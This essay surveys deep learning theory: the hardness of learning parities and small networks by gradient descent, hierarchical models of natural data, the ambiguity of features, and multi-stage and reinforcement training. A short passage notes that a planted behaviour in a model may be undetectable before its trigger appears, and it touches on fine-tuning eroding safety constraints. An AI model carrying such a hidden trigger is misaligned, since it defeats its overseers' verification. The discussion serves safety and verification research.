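Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero. In this sense they are at right angles to each other, like the axes of a graph. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations between any one function g and all the parities add up to at most the average of g². The 2^d parities have to share this fixed total, so the average share is tiny. If G² is an upper limit on the average squared size of ∇p, the variance of the gradient over the random choice of parity is at most

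G²/2^d

For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is therefore typically no larger than about G/33,000. The average gradient over n random examples has a sampling error of about G/√n, so a batch needs about a billion examples to bring the error down to that size. For d = 100, it needs about 10³⁰ examples.

This bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help, but it assumes that nobody knows the subset in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits, because its designers can build that target into the architecture. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the bound to families of targets that are only approximately independent of one another, so the targets need not be exactly orthogonal.

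The argument applies to the average gradient over many examples, with some error, but the gradient on one example carries much more information. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the initial weights are carefully chosen, which requires no knowledge of the target. Developers do not initialise networks this way, so this result affects how theorists should state the theorem more than it affects practice.

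### Hardness beyond parity

Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017), in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, proved a result similar to the one for parities, but for natural inputs and the functions that small networks with one hidden layer compute. The inputs can come from any log-concave distribution, a class that includes the normal distribution. The proof shows that statistical query algorithms, which learn only by requesting approximate averages over the data, need exponentially many queries. The result still holds after small changes to the target network's weights, so it does not depend on finely tuned values. Song and colleagues describe every known variant of stochastic gradient descent as a statistical query algorithm, but the later result on small batches shows that this description is too broad.

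Other theorems cover every efficient algorithm but rely on unproved assumptions from cryptography. Their proofs show that an efficient learner could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves such a result for ReLU networks with two hidden layers and normally distributed inputs. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with only one hidden layer when the labels contain a little random noise. It rules out even weak learning, which only requires doing slightly better than a trivial guess.

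All these results concern finding good weights, whereas the NP-completeness theorem concerns checking existing ones. Cryptography also limits checking. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* warns that a planted behaviour may be impossible to detect before its trigger appears, so a verifier that sees only the finished weights cannot always expect to find the behaviour or prove that it is absent.

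### What a theory must assume about data

The hardness theorems prove that difficult targets exist but do not show that they are common, so they are consistent with the everyday success of deep learning. They do rule out any explanation which implies that gradient descent efficiently learns every function a network can represent, because networks can represent parities, which gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that a correct explanation has to use some property that practical targets have and the worst targets lack.

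The no-free-lunch theorem showed that learners need an assumption because the training data alone do not contain enough information. With parity, the data do contain enough information, but gradient descent cannot extract it. A preference for simple functions is not enough, because a short program can compute any parity on 30 bits. The assumption has to be that real data are simple in a way that gradient descent can exploit.

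Furman and colleagues looked for the source of the difficulty in tree tensor networks, which extend deep linear networks by arranging the layers as a tree. Each node multiplies together the signals from its branches. Unlike deep linear networks, these networks can compute parities. Furman and colleagues ruled out one possible source by proving that training cannot get stuck in a local minimum at settings that have the smallest norm for the function they compute, provided that the network can represent the target exactly. A local minimum here means a setting that is worse than the best one but better than everything near it. Gradient flow that starts at one of these smallest-norm settings only passes through other smallest-norm settings.

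They suggest that saddle points cause the trouble. At a saddle point the slope is zero, although some direction leads downhill. For the parity of n bits, they found a half-trained setting near which the loss cannot fall faster than the distance moved to the power n/2 + 1. With 16 bits, the power is 9. If the loss falls by cs⁹ at distance s, gradient flow that starts at s = 0.01 takes about 1.6 × 10¹²/c units of time to reach s = 1. At an ordinary saddle, where the loss falls by cs², it takes only 2.3/c.

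Furman and colleagues do not prove that training stalls at this setting, and random noise in the gradients might help it escape. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that saddle points caused the failures in their own experiments. But the two accounts may be compatible, since the gradient also carries little signal at a very flat saddle.

Intermediate steps are one property that makes a target easier. Write each bit as +1 or −1, and compare two targets:

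x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

No single coordinate correlates with the first target, so the gradient initially gives no obvious sign of which coordinates matter. The second target correlates with x₁. Once the network has picked out x₁, it needs to add only x₂ to find the next term, and then only x₃ to find the one after that. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues measure the difficulty of such targets by their leap complexity, the largest number of new coordinates that a learner must discover at once.

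Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw the same effect in an experiment with images. Each input was a set of k small pictures of a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. Networks trained only on the final label learned slowly, and at larger k they made no visible progress. Networks also trained on the slope of each line learned much faster, in runs of 2,500 steps instead of 20,000. Human writing often includes the steps of an argument, which may be partly why language models can learn from it.

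Targets that depend on only a few coordinates are also easier to learn, up to a point. If k of n bits are relevant, a learner could try every subset of size k, which takes about n^k steps. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), theorists conjecture that when the labels are noisy, the exponent must grow in proportion to k, even with unlimited examples. If the exponent equals k, finding three relevant bits among 1,000 takes about 10⁹ steps, and finding ten takes about 10³⁰.

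*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes results in which gradient descent finds a few relevant bits by gradually amplifying the corresponding coordinates during a long plateau in performance. A developer who watched only the accuracy would have no warning of the jump that follows.

Telgarsky suggests making the missing assumption explicit, as computer scientists do when they assume that P ≠ NP. A theorist would assume that gradient descent finds, in time polynomial in 1/ε, a function f with

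L(f) ≤ ε and Reg(f) ≤ 1/ε

where L is the loss and Reg is some measure of complexity. The theorist could then work out the consequences while other researchers try to prove the assumption. This seems a sensible way to divide the labour, but someone still has to choose Reg. For ordinary multilayer networks, Telgarsky considers even empirical guesses to be largely open.

### Models of natural data

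A proof can use an assumption about real data only if the assumption is precise. Nobody has a formula that defines the distribution of English sentences or photographs, so many theorems assume normally distributed inputs or random bits instead.

Researchers know some statistical regularities of language, but these are much too weak to define it. Zipf's law, for example, holds that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the most common word appears about ten times as often as the tenth most common. A program that drew words independently with these frequencies would satisfy the law but produce nonsense. Simon and colleagues list Zipf's law along with similar patterns in images and sound.

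A more ambitious approach models data as a hierarchy. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) does this with simple grammars. In one basic version, a class label such as "kitchen" splits into a pair of symbols, each of which splits into another pair, and so on for L levels. Each symbol can split into any of m interchangeable pairs. The theorist draws the rules at random once and keeps them fixed, and the learner receives only the bottom row of symbols and the class.

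With L = 5 and m = 4, the bottom row has 32 symbols. Producing it takes 31 replacements with four options each, so every class has 4³¹, or about 5 × 10¹⁸, versions. A learner that memorised examples would never see more than a tiny fraction of them. But Cagnetta and colleagues (2024) found that a deep network needs only about

C × m^L

examples for C classes. With ten classes, that is 10,240. Doubling the input to 64 symbols adds one level and multiplies the requirement by four, so in this case the number of examples grows with the square of the input's length.

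The network needs so few examples because interchangeable pairs of symbols appear equally often in any given class. Once the sample is large enough to reveal this, the network can treat those pairs as equivalent, which in effect shortens the input from 32 symbols to 16. It then repeats the process at the next level. A shallow method that processes the whole input at once does not use this shortcut.

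Favero applied the same idea to diffusion models, which generate data by starting from noise and removing it in steps. They too can learn these grammars from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the data. The theory also makes a prediction that researchers can test without knowing the grammar. When a diffusion model removes a little noise that was added to a photograph, the result shows the same kind of object with different details. Beyond a certain amount of added noise, the kind of object should change abruptly, while some small details of the original survive as parts of the new picture. Favero reports finding this transition in both images and text.

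This is good evidence that natural data have a layered structure, since a model without layers gives no reason to expect a sharp change at one level and a gradual one at another. It does not test the formula for the number of examples, because nobody knows the values of m and L for English. This version of the model also assumes that every branch has the same depth and that separate branches develop independently. Real language breaks these rules. For example, the meaning of a pronoun can depend on a sentence from several pages earlier. The grammar is a useful test case for theories of learning, but a proof about it would not cover the prompts that people send to a chatbot.

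### What counts as a feature

A theory can't meet the structure requirement without defining what a network has learned internally. Researchers usually call the units of learned structure "features", but they use the word in different ways. Telgarsky compares a network with its linearised version, whose features stay fixed. If the linearised version needs many more examples to reach the same error, the network must have learned useful features. This test is precise, but it doesn't identify the features or what they represent.

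Interpretability researchers want to identify individual features, which leads to an ambiguity. Suppose two hidden neurons hold the values

h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b

where a is 1 when a prompt mentions a medicine, b is 1 when it mentions a child, and both are otherwise 0. The next layer can recover a as (h₁ + h₂)/2, and it can equally well use h₁ directly. The network's output is the same whether we describe it in terms of a and b or in terms of h₁ and h₂, so its behaviour does not determine which pair is the real one.

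A common solution is to prefer the sparser description, in which each quantity is active less often. If 1% of prompts mention a medicine, another 1% mention a child and none mention both, then a and b are each active on 1% of prompts, while h₁ and h₂ are each active on 2%. The sparser description is therefore a and b. But on a children's ward, the two topics might always appear together. Then h₂ is always zero, and h₁ and h₂ are the sparser description. The weights are the same in both cases, so under this definition a network's features depend on the inputs as well as on the network. This complicates a safety proof that has to hold after a distribution shift.

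Simon and colleagues hope that a formal definition will emerge from the study of training. One might, but it would also have to match concepts that people care about, such as belief, and a mathematically natural definition might not.

### Finite networks and practical optimisers

The remaining obstacles are mostly matters of effort. Each existing theory covers part of training, and the theories are hard to combine. This difficulty begins with the infinite limits that make many of them solvable.

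Real networks have finite width, depth and data, and Simon and colleagues point out that the order in which a theorist takes these to infinity can change the result. For example, when a signal passes through L random linear layers of width N, each layer multiplies its squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/N. With N = 1,000 and ten layers, the squared length varies by about 14% between random starts. With 1,000 layers, its median falls to about 37% of the original value. Taking the width to infinity first removes the variation at any fixed depth, whereas the signal shrinks to zero if the depth goes to infinity first.

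The useful quantity here is the ratio of depth to width, but other problems involve other ratios. To study how the loss depends on model size, theorists have to let the model and the dataset grow together, because a network of infinite width can fit any fixed dataset perfectly. They have made progress on many such ratios separately, but a modern transformer also has several attention heads, long inputs and sometimes many specialised subnetworks, which all add sizes that a theory has to account for.

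The optimiser Adam also complicates the theory, because its path depends on which axes we use to describe the weights. Plain gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so its path doesn't depend on the axes. If the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step is parallel to (1, 1), because Adam divides each coordinate by its own size. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is parallel to the gradient instead. A theory of Adam therefore has to account for the choice of axes as well as the shape of the loss. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem why Adam and similar methods train large language models better than plain gradient descent does.

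UK AISI names other practices that theory does not yet explain, including momentum, normalisation layers and training that prepares a network for low-precision weights. It wants researchers to catalogue them and either explain each one or show that theory can safely omit it. A proof about a training method would need this catalogue, because a theorem that omits normalisation layers covers a different method from the one developers use.

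### Training in several stages

A deployed language model has usually been trained first to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning from human preferences or automatic checks. Most theorems cover only one of these stages, because they assume one loss, one data distribution and a convenient starting point such as small random weights. The second stage instead starts from whatever weights the first one produced.

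Even in a linear model, the order of the training stages can determine the result. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent trains the model to completion in each stage, first to output 1 for the input (1, 0), then to output 0 for the input (1, 1).

| Training | Final weights | Output for (1, 0), should be 1 | Output for (1, 1), should be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
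| First example, then second | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second example, then first | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

If the first example represents a safety rule, training on the second has half erased it, even though some setting of the weights satisfies both. UK AISI asks how quickly models forget safety constraints during repeated fine-tuning, and whether anyone can derive an upper limit on that rate. We can calculate the rate in this example because we know the exact weights after the first stage. We could not get those weights from a theorem about pretraining that gives only an average loss.

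The stages are therefore hard to connect even if theorists solve each one separately. For example, a theorem about the direction the weights approach after infinite training gives no basis for applying a theorem that assumes a random start. The conclusion about each stage would have to supply the assumptions for the next.

### Data that depend on the learner

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the data change as the model does. UK AISI asks whether theories of ordinary training can be extended to this case. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the better one with probability

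p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

Consider a model that gives the better of two answers with probability p. If developers show the model the better answer, ordinary training raises the parameter θ at a rate proportional to 1 − p. If the model has to find the answer itself, and receives a reward of 1 for the better answer and 0 for the other, the average rate is proportional to p(1 − p). At the same learning rate, with p = 0.001, reinforcement learning starts 1,000 times more slowly.

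It is also less predictable. Over 500 attempts at this probability, the model has a 61% chance of never giving the better answer, in which case it learns nothing. If it gives the answer early by chance, p rises and it gives the answer more often. Two runs with identical settings can therefore train on different data and end up behaving differently.

A theory has to predict both the network's attempts and its weights, and each depends on the other. Generalisation bounds do not directly apply, and regret bounds do not yet cover large networks trained by gradient descent. It seems that more work could overcome this obstacle, although parity-like tasks, in which no partial attempt earns a reward, would remain hard.

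### Four sceptical arguments

Some researchers doubt that a general theory is possible or worth the trouble, partly because able people have tried for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent and unusually easy to measure, that many more researchers now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. All this is true, but supporters of an unsuccessful programme could make similar points at any time. Successful predictions, such as the transfer of learning rates between models of different sizes, are better evidence that a theory is possible. The hardness theorems also explain some of the apparent failure, since a guarantee for arbitrary data was never possible.

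Another objection is that the models theorists can solve are too different from large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that extending the theory to large language models will take a long time, but argue that theories of small parts are already useful, for example in designing optimisers and tracing outputs back to training data. This is a good answer for engineering, where developers can test whether a method works, but a weaker one for verification, because a proof fails if any step is missing. For example, a precise theory of learning rates would not make up for the lack of a theory of reinforcement learning.

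A third group argues that what matters is a model's behaviour, and that theories of weights and gradients are too fine-grained to capture it. Simon and colleagues reply that the study of behaviour is the psychology of deep learning, alongside its physics and biology, and expect researchers to need all three. The sceptics are right that researchers can study behaviour without a theory of weights and gradients, and *Emergent Misalignment* reported an important effect found by asking a model questions. But asking questions cannot rule out rare failures or behaviour with an unknown trigger. Most of the theoretical work also remains to be done, because nobody has derived a result like emergent misalignment from the equations of training.

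The remaining argument is that AI systems will develop the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues give three answers: theory is already useful, progress will probably come from experts working with AI, and people need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI systems. The third answer is the most durable. The second is a forecast, and results from 2026 only partly support it, since they show AI systems doing a growing share of the mathematics.

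### What AI systems have contributed

The AI system GPT-6 Astra found a new result in learning theory when it improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound, although the researchers had already defined the problem.

Furman and colleagues proved their theorems about tree tensor networks themselves, then had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 translate the two main ones into Lean to check them. A separate program confirmed that the Lean proofs established the intended formal statements and relied only on permitted axioms. The researchers compared those statements with the ones in the paper. The work also exposed a gap in the original proof, which had overlooked the case where the target is zero everywhere, and they repaired it.

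The machine-checked part covers the absence of bad local minima and the location of the saddle points. It omits the result on how flat the saddle is for parity and the proof that a path along which the loss never increases always leads downhill. The Lean version also defines the network's output slightly differently, and the argument that the two definitions agree is written in prose rather than checked in Lean.

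AI could therefore speed up the parts of the theory that mainly take effort, such as corrections for finite width or the analysis of a new optimiser. It cannot overturn the hardness theorems, but it might find realistic assumptions about data under which they do not apply. Definitions are harder to delegate, because Lean can check that a conclusion follows from a model of language but not that the model resembles real language. Furman and colleagues make the same point about toy models, and leave it to experiments to test whether their assumptions fit reality.
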